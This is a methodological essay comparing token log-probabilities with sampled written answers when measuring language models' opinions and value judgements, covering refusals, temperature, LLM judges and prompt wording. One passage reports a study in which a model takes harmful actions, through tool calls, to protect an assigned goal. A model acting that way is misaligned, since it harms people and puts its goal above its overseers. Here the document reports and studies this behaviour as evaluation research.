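Once each reply has a label, the usual estimate of an option's probability is its frequency, n/N, where n is the number of replies that choose the option and N is the number of samples. How large N has to be is a separate problem. The formula also leaves open what to do with the r replies that choose none of the K options. Researchers have three common rules:

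- Drop them: n / (N − r)
- Spread them equally over the options: (n + r/K) / N
- Count them as an answer of their own: n/N for each option, and r/N for no valid choice

In a hypothetical example, a model answers the question about video surveillance in public areas 20 times, and eight of its replies don't choose an option.

| Reply | Count | Drop | Spread | Count as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
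| A. Definitely should have the right | 1 | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| B. Probably should | 7 | 58% | 45% | 35% |
| C. Probably should not | 3 | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| D. Definitely should not | 1 | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| No valid choice | 8 | | | 40% |

If the researcher drops the eight replies, a clear majority of the remaining answers are "probably should". If the researcher spreads the eight across the options, "probably should" still leads but has no majority. If the researcher counts them as a separate category, the most common result is no choice.

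The choice of rule can reverse a comparison between models. For example, a second model might always choose an option and support surveillance (A or B) in 12 of 20 replies, or 60%. The first model's 20 replies give 67% support after dropping, 60% after spreading and 40% after counting, so it can appear more favourable to surveillance than the second model, equally favourable or less favourable, depending on the rule.

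Each rule has a drawback. Dropping invalid replies, like renormalising, assumes that they would have divided among the options as the valid ones did. Shen and colleagues spread them equally across the options because, they argue, a reply without a valid option adds no information. They note that this doesn't change which option wins a majority vote. But it pulls every distribution towards equal shares, so a model that always refuses looks perfectly balanced. The result also depends on the questionnaire, because on a scale with three favourable options and one unfavourable, three quarters of every refusal would count as support. Counting refusals separately requires no assumption about how they would have divided, but the categories then no longer match those of a human survey that leaves out non-answers. Wang and colleagues counted refusals separately, using one label both for replies that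 picked a listed "Refused" option and for replies that declined in the model's own words.

Studies that compare models with people often drop invalid replies. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) excludes replies that don't match an option and requires at least 10% of the simulated replies to each question to be valid, a lenient threshold that all its questions met.

Dropping invalid replies can also make a comparison unfair if some models, groups or questions produce more of them than others. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compares two ways of getting models to answer as members of demographic groups, using a model called OpinionGPT and describing the group in the prompt. OpinionGPT gave more invalid replies, and its rate varied more from group to group. Both approaches had invalid-reply rates above 10% on questions with numeric scales. After invalid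 replies are dropped, an apparent difference between two groups may partly reflect which replies remained.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) instead removes a whole question if at least one model completely refused to answer it, which keeps the set of questions the same for every model. But the removed questions included one asking where respondents place themselves on a left–right scale and one asking how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. Human respondents also skipped these two most often, so the rule removes some of the questions whose answers would be most useful to a study of values.

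### The case for text

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for reading what models write. The study used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models, ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options.

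Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models the statements and options without telling them to choose. The open model Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one 76% of the time. The researchers then added instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to warnings that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose. With these instructions, at least 81% of the replies from the two GPT-3.5 models were valid. The GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers, and the Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt included threats. Whether a model appeared to have a political opinion therefore depended on how the researchers prompted it. These models are from 2023, and current ones may comply at different rates.

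Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies and found that 95 stressed the model's inability to hold an opinion. But 63 presented arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to answer. A researcher who dropped all 100 as refusals would lose the 22 one-sided replies and the 63 that argued both sides.

Three arguments favour reading a value judgement from generated text. First, people worry about a model's values because users read its replies, and users rarely ask it to pick from four options. Second, a refusal or a condition can be part of the judgement. In one scenario from *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, a government monitors people in shelters after a hurricane. A model might accept this only until the emergency ends, and a single-digit answer would leave out that condition. Third, a forced format can create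 an opinion. If a model wouldn't take a side by default, the side it takes when forced to choose is weak evidence of a value it expresses elsewhere. Didenko and colleagues cite a small example from CDEval, an earlier benchmark that made models choose between two cultural values. When its creators checked six free-text replies from GPT-4, five were balanced.

Röttger and colleagues also tested what happens when the model takes a side in its own words. They asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write, for example, a blog post about each statement, and told them to clearly agree or disagree. GPT-4 then classified the texts. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model agreed under most of the multiple-choice prompts and disagreed under most of the writing prompts. Classification errors can't explain such a large gap, since GPT-4 matched human labels on 99% of a sample of Mistral's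 texts and 100% of GPT-3.5's. (The task was fairly easy. The models had to take a clear stance, and always guessing "disagree" would have been right 79% of the time.)

However, no statement moved from disagreement to agreement. This one-way shift could come from a tendency to agree with statements in questionnaires, or to argue against them in essays. The experiment shows that the format changes the answer, but not which format is closer to the model's view. Across the ten writing prompts, GPT-3.5 also gave contradictory answers on 13 statements, and Mistral on 10. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend limiting claims to the setting a study tested.

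### What fixed formats have in their favour

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed options leave out much of a model's reasoning, but defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and practical way to compare many models. It also cites earlier findings that models lean in the same political direction across different tests. These are good reasons to use fixed options for ranking models on questionnaires. They don't resolve Röttger and colleagues' objection, because agreement among questionnaires can't show that free-text answers would agree with them.

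Some problems with forced choice also come from the options offered. Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025), in *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to models, report that 67% of the models in their earlier tests significantly favoured the middle option on five-point scales, and 89% did on eleven-point scales. The Political Compass Test has no middle option. Adding one, or a "don't know", would let a model avoid taking a side without writing a paragraph that someone has to interpret. But Röttger and colleagues found that the invalid replies varied too much for even a longer list of options to capture them well.

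The strongest objection to using generated text is that the parser adds errors, which may not cancel out. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had language models sort Germans' written reasons for taking part in surveys. Mistral put too many answers in the category for people who want to give their opinion, and Llama tended to put in too few. A GPT model gave no category to more than 60% of the answers that people had labelled "no reason", but almost always categorised the others. If a judge model treats refusals to take a side similarly, they would disappear from the data before the researcher decided how to count them.

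An LLM judge's own training can also affect its ratings. The human rights study first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as its judge, but it refused more than half the time. The researchers replaced it with GPT-4.1, which they note may share biases with the models it rates. They also translated non-English replies into English before GPT-4.1 rated them. In a check with Gemma 3 27B, translation made little difference for most languages, but for Zulu it moved the average rating towards endorsing limits on rights.

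Errors like these can look like a difference in values between models. Suppose a judge reads one in five refusals as mild agreement and makes no other mistakes. It would add ten percentage points of agreement to a model that refuses half the time and none to a model that never refuses. The judge would be right on 90% of the first model's replies and all of the second's, so its accuracy averaged over the two models would be 95%. Only checking the judge's accuracy separately for each model would reveal the source of the extra agreement.

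## When the two measures must agree and why they come apart

Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 30% as the first token of its reply, and a researcher samples 1,000 replies at temperature 1. About 300 of them will open with "B", because the software draws the first token from the same distribution that the researcher would read as log-probabilities. As the number of replies N grows, the share approaches the probability:

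(number of replies that open with t) / N → p(t | x)

If a model answers the same prompt many times, the share of answers that begin with a given token approaches that token's probability. This follows from the law of large numbers and holds for any model or question, provided the temperature is 1 and the software samples from the whole vocabulary. Many programs drop the least probable tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

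The rule applies to first tokens, but a value judgement is expressed in the answer. The first token identifies the answer if every reply opens with its chosen option and keeps to it. First-token probabilities and sampled answers then both estimate the same distribution of answers, and any difference between them is sampling error. *Beyond Sycophancy* relies on this when it compares Claude's sampled replies with other models' logprobs.

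### Replies that open with something else

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models moral scenarios with two possible actions each. They defined the "action likelihood" as the total probability of all token sequences that express a preference for an action, which is the same sum over replies as π(o). They estimated it by sampling replies at temperature 1. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also uses the action likelihood.

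Grouping the replies by their first token shows what first-token scoring leaves out:

π(o) = Σ p(t | x) · P(o | x, t), over all first tokens t

Here P(o | x, t) is the probability that a reply opening with t ends in option o. First-token scoring keeps only the terms where t is a token for o and treats this probability as 1 in each of them, so it leaves out replies that open with any other token and reach o later.

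For example, a researcher asks a model whether a newspaper should publish a leaked document that exposes corruption but could endanger its source. Option A is to publish it, and option B is to withhold it. The model usually opens with a preamble such as "This is a difficult decision". The figures in this example are invented.

| Opening | Probability | Ends in A | Ends in B | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
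| "A" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| "B" | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Preamble | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| All replies | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

First-token scoring uses only the probabilities of A (0.02) and B (0.06). After renormalising, A gets 25% and B gets 75%, so the model seems to lean strongly towards holding the document back. But only 13% of the replies end in B, while 37% end in A and 50% refuse. If the refusals are dropped, 74% of the remaining replies choose A, so two careful researchers using different measures could still report opposite preferences for the same model and prompt.

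The size of the gap depends on the coverage C. If replies that open with a letter keep to it, and r(o) is the share of all other replies that end in o, then

π(o) − q(o) = (1 − C) · (r(o) − q(o))

When coverage (C) is 94%, the gap can't exceed six percentage points for any option. In the newspaper example, C is 8%, q(B) is 75% and r(B) is 7.6%, so the gap is 0.92 × (7.6 − 75) ≈ −62 points.

Some evidence suggests that the probabilities of the answer letters can mean very little when the model is about to write something else. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested this on questions with correct answers in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. On a set of four-option science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored 31.8% by its first-token probabilities, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers started its reply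 with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", it scored 98.3%. Adding an instruction to the prompt worked almost as well, at 98.1%. The low score evidently didn't reflect the model's ability to answer the questions. Value questions have no accuracy score to reveal the same failure, so the resulting probabilities would look like an ordinary set of opinions.

### Why greedy replies that open with an option rarely mismatch

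Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main comparison of first-token probabilities and written answers, which limits the possible causes of the mismatches they found.

1. Greedy decoding always begins with the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.
2. If that token is one of the scored option tokens, it is also the most probable of the option tokens.
3. First-token scoring therefore picks the same option that the reply opens with.
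4. The two measures can differ only if the reply later moves to another option.

So under greedy decoding, nearly all mismatches must come from replies that don't open with a scored option token. If a model's two measures disagree on 60% of questions, then roughly 60% or more of its greedy replies open some other way. The share may be higher than the mismatch rate because a reply that opens with a preamble can still end in the option that first-token scoring picked.

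The two measures can disagree when a reply begins with a word that looks like an option. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article and not a choice. A mismatch can also come from a first token "1" that turns into "10", from adding up the probabilities of several spellings of an option, as *RBCorr* (2026) does, or from a parser error. A disclaimer after the answer doesn't count as a change of answer, though. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model chose "somewhat favorable" on a question about NATO and then added that it has no personal opinions, and their annotators still recorded the choice.

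*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* comes close to testing directly whether a model keeps to its choice. It gives Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal that the model can preserve only by doing harm. In one experiment, the researchers inserted the answer token for either the harmful option or the refusal, and then asked the model to act by calling one of two tools. After the harmful token, the model took the harmful action about 98.1% of the time. After the refusal token, it did so 3.4% of the time. If w is the probability of the harmful token, the overall rate is roughly

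P(harmful action) = 0.981 · w + 0.034 · (1 − w)

At w = 50%, this gives 51%, so the token probability predicts the action almost perfectly. But at w = 0.1%, it gives 3.5%, which is 35 times w. Small departures from a stated choice hardly change the probability of a close decision, but they can account for almost all the probability of a rare one. The experiment allowed only two answer tokens, so it tests whether the model keeps to its choice, but not how often it would have started its answer with some other token.

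### Temperature

Even if every reply is a single letter, a temperature below 1 makes the two measures differ by increasing the leading option's share and shrinking the least probable options proportionally most. Shen and colleagues point out that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. With two options, that temperature cuts the option's probability to about 4%. At temperature 1, the chance of missing it would be 59%, because of the small sample alone.

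In a longer reply, temperature acts on every token, so it can change both how often the model refuses and which option it chooses most. Suppose the newspaper model makes only two choices, each with one token: how to open and, after a preamble, which answer to give. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raises its refusals from 50% to 59% and cuts answers of B from 13% to under 6%. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that refusals and mismatches with the first-token choice became less common as they raised the temperature, although the answers became less consistent.

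### The top option and the whole distribution

Comparing top options ignores how strongly the model favours them. Shen and colleagues give the example of the distributions [0.1, 0.9] and [0.4, 0.6], which count as a match because both favour the second option. Conversely, distributions of 51–49 and 49–51 are almost identical but count as a mismatch.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the distributions themselves. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

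JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(o) log₂(P(o)/M(o)) + ½ Σ Q(o) log₂(Q(o)/M(o))

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Shen and colleagues' pair gives 0.09, and the 51–49 pair gives less than 0.001.

Comparing the most probable option with a single sampled reply can also create mismatches. If a model always answers with one letter and assigns a probability of 60% to A and 40% to B, the sampled reply will differ from the top option 40% of the time, even though neither measurement is faulty. Over many replies, the majority answer would be A, and the frequencies of A and B would approach 60% and 40%.

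### A check on calorie estimates

*Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights* (Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu, 2026) compared token probabilities and sampled answers on a question unrelated to values. Seven open-weight models estimated the energy in 168 foods at nine stated weights each. The study measured the elasticity of the estimates, which is how strongly they grew with the weight. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the weight doubles the estimate, while at 0.7 doubling it raises the estimate by only 62%.

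The researchers calculated the elasticity from three sampled answers per prompt and again from the token probabilities. For the second calculation, they fixed the model's answer up to where the number begins, worked out the probability of each number the model could write, token by token, and took the median of that distribution. Median coverage ranged from 94.3% to 100% across the models. The difference between the two elasticities ranged from −0.008 to 0.044 across all seven models.

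This is encouraging, but it isn't a strict test of the identity. The researchers sampled each model with its published settings, and only gpt-oss-20b and Phi-4, which had none, ran at temperature 1 without truncation. Llama 3.3 70B ran at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, which would turn probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5% into 71%, 29% and zero. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers read the probabilities after reasoning text that already stated the answer, so agreement is unsurprising. Phi-4 is therefore the cleanest case, with elasticities of 0.709 from the probabilities and 0.692 from the samples. Riccio and colleagues note that the check also covers only how the distributions scale overall. Two distributions for the same food could have very different spreads without affecting it.

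Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, found that token probabilities and generated scores matched closely but not exactly in GPT-4o mini, a closed model. They asked it to score 96,800 journal articles on a four-point scale, five times each, and compared the probabilities from one run with the scores from the others. In one example, the reply was "Score: 3*". At the first token, "Score" had a probability of 77% and "3" had only 0.06%. At the fourth token, where the score appeared, "3" had 99.7%. Thelwall and Yang therefore read the probabilities at the first score in each reply. This works well for short replies with a predictable opening, but it gives the score probabilities only for the opening that the model wrote.

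Their data also show that a closed model's probabilities can't be assumed to be fixed. Four of five replies to the same request read "Score: 3*", but the probability of a 3 was 82% in two of them and 92% in the other two. If the probabilities vary between requests, the frequency of an answer over many requests approaches their average, and the probability from a single request can be several percentage points away from that average.

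### A different prompt is a different question

Some comparisons change the prompt along with the measure. A researcher might read token probabilities after "Answer with a number from 1 to 5" and then sample replies to "What do you think of this policy?" A gap between the results may come entirely from the wording, since the two prompts might produce different results even under the same measure.

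This effect can be large. When Riccio and colleagues replaced their detailed prompt with a plain question that asked only for the number, Phi-4's elasticity fell from 0.692 to 0.294. Switching from sampled answers to token probabilities had changed it by only 0.017.

The same thing happens with value conflicts. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions* put 94 of its conflicts into short fictional scenarios and measured the answer probabilities as before. When the model was evenly split on a conflict in the short prompt, the fitted line put the probability of the harmful option in the scenario at only about 0.05%. The researchers then kept the scenarios and changed the form of the reply. The average probability of the harmful option was 37.5% when the model had to choose between two labels. The model took the harmful course in 47.8% of replies when it described its next action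 in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to call one of five tools. These gaps can't be attributed to the choice between probabilities and text alone, because picking a label, describing an action and carrying one out are different tasks, even when the conflict is the same.

*Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) cites Hu and Levy's results as a reason to measure probabilities directly. But Hu and Levy measured probabilities for both kinds of prompt. They were comparing different questions, so their results don't show that sampled answers would diverge from the token probabilities for the same prompt.

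To account for wording, Scherrer and colleagues ask about each scenario in six forms, using three templates with two orders of the actions each, and average the results with equal weights. They acknowledge that other weights could lead to different conclusions. Researchers can compare such an average with token probabilities only if they read the probabilities for the same six forms and weight them the same way.

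*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* compares five-point ratings read from log-probabilities with paragraphs sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and then judged, so the prompt, the temperature and the measure all change. The study reports clear differences between the two and attributes them to the response format. The differences could also come from the temperature, the judge or replies to the rating prompt that don't open with a digit.

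One more set of samples would separate these explanations. For models without available logprobs, the study sampled ten replies to the rating prompt at temperature 1. Doing the same for the other models, but with more replies and a count of those that give no rating, would show whether their logprobs match their written ratings. If they match, the remaining difference must come from asking for a paragraph, the lower temperature or the judge. Sampling the paragraphs at temperature 1 too would remove temperature as a possible cause.

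## Documented mismatches on value questions

Wang and colleagues showed how far first-token probabilities can differ from written answers on opinion questions. They took both measurements from the same prompt, so the wording of the question can't explain a difference between them. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* covers newer models, but it uses different prompts to get ratings and paragraphs.

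### Opinion questions under one prompt

Wang and colleagues used the 414 questions in OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys, that ask for views on public issues. They tested three Llama 2 chat models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, all of which have since been replaced by newer models.

Each question came with one of four instructions:

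- **Low:** select one of the listed options.
- **Medium:** the same, and "only give a single letter".
- **High:** the same as low, and "start your answer with a single letter".
- **Example:** the same as low, followed by a dummy question with the options "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3" and the answer "C".

Wang and colleagues asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and averaged the mismatch rate over the ten orders. The models answered by greedy decoding. The options included "Refused", so a model whose written answer was a refusal counted as a match if the letter for "Refused" was the most probable first token among the option letters.

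Among the Llama 2 models, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% (about 55 of the 414 questions) at 70 billion. The Mistral models generally had lower rates than the Llama models. The high instruction produced fewer mismatches than the low one in every model except the newer Mistral 7B, but it didn't eliminate them. Both trends make sense, since larger models and stricter instructions should produce fewer replies that open with something other than a letter.

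Averages can hide disagreements of this kind. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with correct answers. For the smallest Llama model, the written answer and the first token differed on 51.4% of the questions, but their accuracy differed by only six points (41.0% for written answers and 34.9% for the first token). Many of the disagreements either cancelled out or were between two wrong answers. Similarly, a model's average position on a political survey could look the same under both measures even if the answers to individual questions differed.

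### Refusals and a copied letter

The smallest Llama model refused 51.4% of the time, and the largest less than 10%. Refusals were a major cause of mismatches but not the only one. If the 51.4% refusal rate and the 66.2% mismatch rate come from the same instruction, replies that didn't refuse account for at least about 15 percentage points of the mismatch rate.

The mismatch was extreme on the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", where the smallest Llama model refused every question and so scored zero on its written answers. Its first-token probabilities still gave an answer to each question, and those answers scored much better. On a value survey, the same model would appear to have a full set of moral opinions when measured by first-token probabilities, despite expressing none in its written answers.

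The newer Mistral 7B refused more often than the older one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training.

The example instruction produced more mismatches than the high instruction in five of the six models. With the largest Llama model, the first-token reading was "C" about 85% of the time under the example instruction, compared with 32.1% under the high instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly over the letters. Refusals explain little of this, and the likely cause is that the answer to the dummy question in the example instruction was also "C".

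Because the options were shuffled each time, 85% on one letter can't reflect the content of the answers. On a question with five options, a model that followed the content would choose each letter about 20% of the time. The shuffling also exposed the problem, because with a fixed order the model would have seemed to hold whichever opinion was listed third.

When Wang and colleagues changed the dummy answer to "A/B/C", both the first-token choices and the written answers shifted from "C" towards "A" and "B". The example therefore affected the written answers too, though less strongly. A worked example makes sense for arithmetic because it can show a correct answer, but an opinion question has no correct answer, so the example mostly suggests a letter.

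### Consistency across option orders

Wang and colleagues also measured how much each model's answer changed when the order of the options changed. They computed the entropy of the ten answers to each question, which is zero if all ten are the same option and rises as the answers spread out. The table gives the averages for two of the instructions.

| Model | Low, first token | Low, text | High, first token | High, text |
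|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The paper concludes that text answers are more consistent than token log-probabilities in five of the six models. The evidence is weaker for the older Mistral 7B, because its text and log-probability figures are the same under the medium and high instructions. In Mixtral, the log-probabilities are more consistent.

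Consistent refusals, rather than consistent opinions, may also explain some of the large advantage of text in the smaller Llama models. All refusals count as one answer, so a model that declines in all ten orders gets a perfect score for consistency. The 7B model refused about half the time and had some of the lowest text entropies. The 70B model seldom refused, and under the high instruction its two figures are almost equal. Recomputing the entropy on only the questions where a model always chose an option would show how much of the advantage comes from refusals.

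### Ratings and paragraphs on human rights

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* uses 144 scenarios covering 24 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Each right has a mild and a severe restriction, and each restriction is set in ordinary times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. GPT-4.1 wrote the scenarios in English, and the researchers translated them with Google Translate into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu.

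Both prompts give the scenario and ask, "Given this context, is this action acceptable?" The rating prompt then defines the five points of the scale and tells the model to respond with only a number. The open-ended prompt asks for an explanation of at most one paragraph and doesn't mention the scale. A judge model, given the five definitions, then scores the paragraph.

The study uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure the gap between the log-probability results and the generated answers. The two matched poorly for Llama 3.3 70B in all eight languages, but closely for Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 235B. For Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, the match was worst in English. Across the models, English had the third-highest divergence, about level with Chinese. Weak training in a language therefore can't be the main explanation, since English is usually the best covered.

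After this comparison, the study bases its conclusions mostly on the paragraphs, in which most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. All the models were also more willing to limit economic, social and cultural rights than political and civil ones. These patterns might look different in the ratings, since the two formats diverged widely for some models.

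### Four annotators and twenty scenarios

Four computer science graduate students rated 20 of the English scenarios on the same five-point scale, and their average rating was 2.86. The study reports how far each model's average was from theirs. Adding each difference to 2.86 gives that model's own average, shown here for five of the eleven models.

| Model | Average rating | Average score of paragraphs | Change |
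|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.10 | 3.71 | +0.61 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.00 | 3.48 | +0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.00 | 3.16 | +0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 3.20 | 3.04 | −0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 2.26 | −0.74 |

Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 have the same average rating, but when they answer in paragraphs, Mistral is more than a point more accepting of restrictions than Claude.

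The researchers emphasize a different result, that no model differed significantly from the students in its ratings but nine of the eleven did in their paragraphs. Eight of these nine were more accepting of restrictions than the students (the text gives seven, but the table shows eight), and Claude was less accepting. The researchers suggest that models that seem well calibrated in a constrained test may diverge from people in more natural use.

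I find this hard to accept on the figures given.

Mistral Medium 3 averaged 0.39 points above the students in its ratings and 0.28 above them in its paragraphs, but only the smaller gap was statistically significant. This may be because the test had far more data for the paragraphs. The rating averages are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests that this comparison used one whole-number rating per scenario from each model, rather than the full distribution from the token probabilities. The paragraph averages are multiples of 0.01, which fits five replies per scenario. If the test counted those 100 replies separately, it could detect smaller differences in the paragraphs than in the ratings.

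The students are also an imprecise baseline. Their individual averages ran from 2.10 to 3.60, a wider range than the models' paragraphs had, and two students gave the same rating only 21% of the time. The students also gave only ratings, so a matching test of the open-ended format would need them to write paragraphs for the same judge to score.

### Separating the measure from the format

Wang and colleagues change only whether the answer is read from the first token or from the whole reply. The human rights study also changes the format, the temperature and the use of a judge.

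Some of the study's own results show that a gap can appear without token probabilities. Logprobs weren't available for Claude Sonnet 4 and Mistral Large 2, so the study sampled their ratings. Both scores for each model therefore come from generated answers, yet Claude has the largest change of the eleven models and Mistral Large 2 the third largest. The format, the temperature or the judge must be responsible for these changes.

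*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows how much format can affect results even when the only measure is generated answers. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, with over 1.35 million calls at temperature 1. In each dilemma, one course of action causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule.

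The basic test asks whether the model approves of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposes it. A consistent model that says "yes" to the first should say "no" to the second. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses the greater-good course when "yes" expresses that choice, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the model's position after cancelling out any pull towards "yes" or "no", and b estimates the pull itself, independent of the position. Suppose a model chooses the greater-good course 20% of the time when that means answering "yes" and 80% of the time when it means answering "no". Its z is 0, meaning no overall lean, and its b is −0.6, a strong pull towards "no". Results from the first wording alone would suggest that the model opposes sacrificing one person for others, while results from the second alone would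 suggest that it supports doing so.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had a b of −0.91 when "yes" was the first option, close to the limit of −1. Huang also tested the reverse order, which let him split this into a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and a pull of 0.21 towards the option printed last. He flags the estimate because fewer complete sets of answers were usable than planned. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning effort set to none, looked nearly unbiased in the same test, at −0.08, but when the options had neutral labels such as A and B, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a pull of 0.42. Every configuration had at least one bias distinguishable from zero.

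Format doesn't always change the result, though. Huang also had the models rate each course of action in 24 different ways and, separately, state a decision in free text, which another model then classified. The median correlation between positions from the ratings and the free text was 0.87. This match is much closer than the human rights study would suggest, perhaps because averaging 24 rating forms removes the quirks of individual forms. The correlation also only measures whether the two methods order the dilemmas similarly. If a model were half a point more permissive in free text on every dilemma, the correlation would stay the same, but a comparison of averages like the one with the four students would show the shift.

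System prompts can affect scores even more than response format does. In the human rights study, paragraph scores were 3.10 points higher on average when an English prompt told the model to defend government authority than when one told it to defend individual rights. In the 20-scenario comparison, every model's average differed by less than one point between ratings and paragraphs.

### Cases of agreement

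Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) come closest to a fair test in which the two measures agree. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, they had models play 100 characters and answer the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test of what people consider relevant to right and wrong. They prompted the models to start with a number from 0 to 5 and then give their reasoning.

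For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues read the probabilities of the six digits and calculated the distribution at other temperatures. From this they derived how much each model's ratings varied when the same character answered the same question repeatedly, and how much its average ratings varied between characters. For the smallest models, they also sampled 50 replies to every question at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The sampled results agreed well with the calculated ones.

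This evidence is useful because one of the figures measures the spread of the answers, which a comparison of top choices would miss. But the design also makes agreement more likely. The parser took the number at the start of each reply, even if the reasoning that followed supported a different rating. The researchers retried when a reply had no valid number, and dropped a character from a model's results if any question still had no rating. The agreement therefore applies to replies that give a rating first, and to averages over thousands of answers, so the two measures could still differ on individual questions.

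GPT-4o gives a less direct example. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. Across their test distributions, the gap between its two most probable tokens ranged from 3.75 to over 16 logits, which makes the leading token between about 40 and several million times as probable as the next. With such gaps, the most probable token and the generated answer will match almost every time.

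Jang and colleagues, who only sampled answers, found a similar concentration on opinion questions. They had GPT-4o answer 20 OpinionQA questions as each of five people, and repeated each of the 100 combinations of person and question 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. This concentration may make agreement on the top option easy to reach, but we can't tell from it whether the model would also defend that option in a paragraph.

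Logprobs and generated answers sometimes agree by definition. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, compares the first token a model generates with the option label that has the highest logprob. At temperature 0, these are identical if the model opens with a label. Its questions have correct answers, so they aren't value questions, but the point applies to any study that counts only the first generated token as the "generated answer". Such a study can't detect the mismatches that Wang and colleagues found.

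### The missing test on current open-weight models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat Wang and colleagues' comparison on current open-weight models using value questions and one fixed prompt. The mismatch rate was much lower in the largest Llama 2 model than in the smallest, which gives some reason to expect lower rates in current models, though this is an inference and not a measurement.

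The closest substitute is a study by Ahnert and colleagues, which generated 32 million simulated survey responses with ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. In the larger models, methods based on token probabilities could predict people's answers about as well as the other methods. In the smaller models, these methods did poorly, partly because they produced more invalid responses. This resembles the pattern in Llama 2. However, the formatting instructions varied with the method, and the study compared each method with human respondents rather than with the other methods, so two methods with similar scores can still disagree on many individual answers.

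Citing Wang and colleagues, the researchers in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* gave models European survey questions without specifying an answer format. Models that hid their thinking, or kept it clearly separate from the answer, often replied with just a number or a single sentence. If current models answer this briefly without being told to, long preambles may be a smaller problem than they were with Llama 2. But the study used only the text of the replies, so it has no token probabilities to compare them with.

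A proper repeat would take fairly little compute. Asking 414 questions in ten orders requires 4,140 short prompts per model for each instruction. Anyone with suitable hardware could run them on a downloaded model and record both the first-token probabilities and the full replies.

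## Which measure is steadier and says more about behaviour

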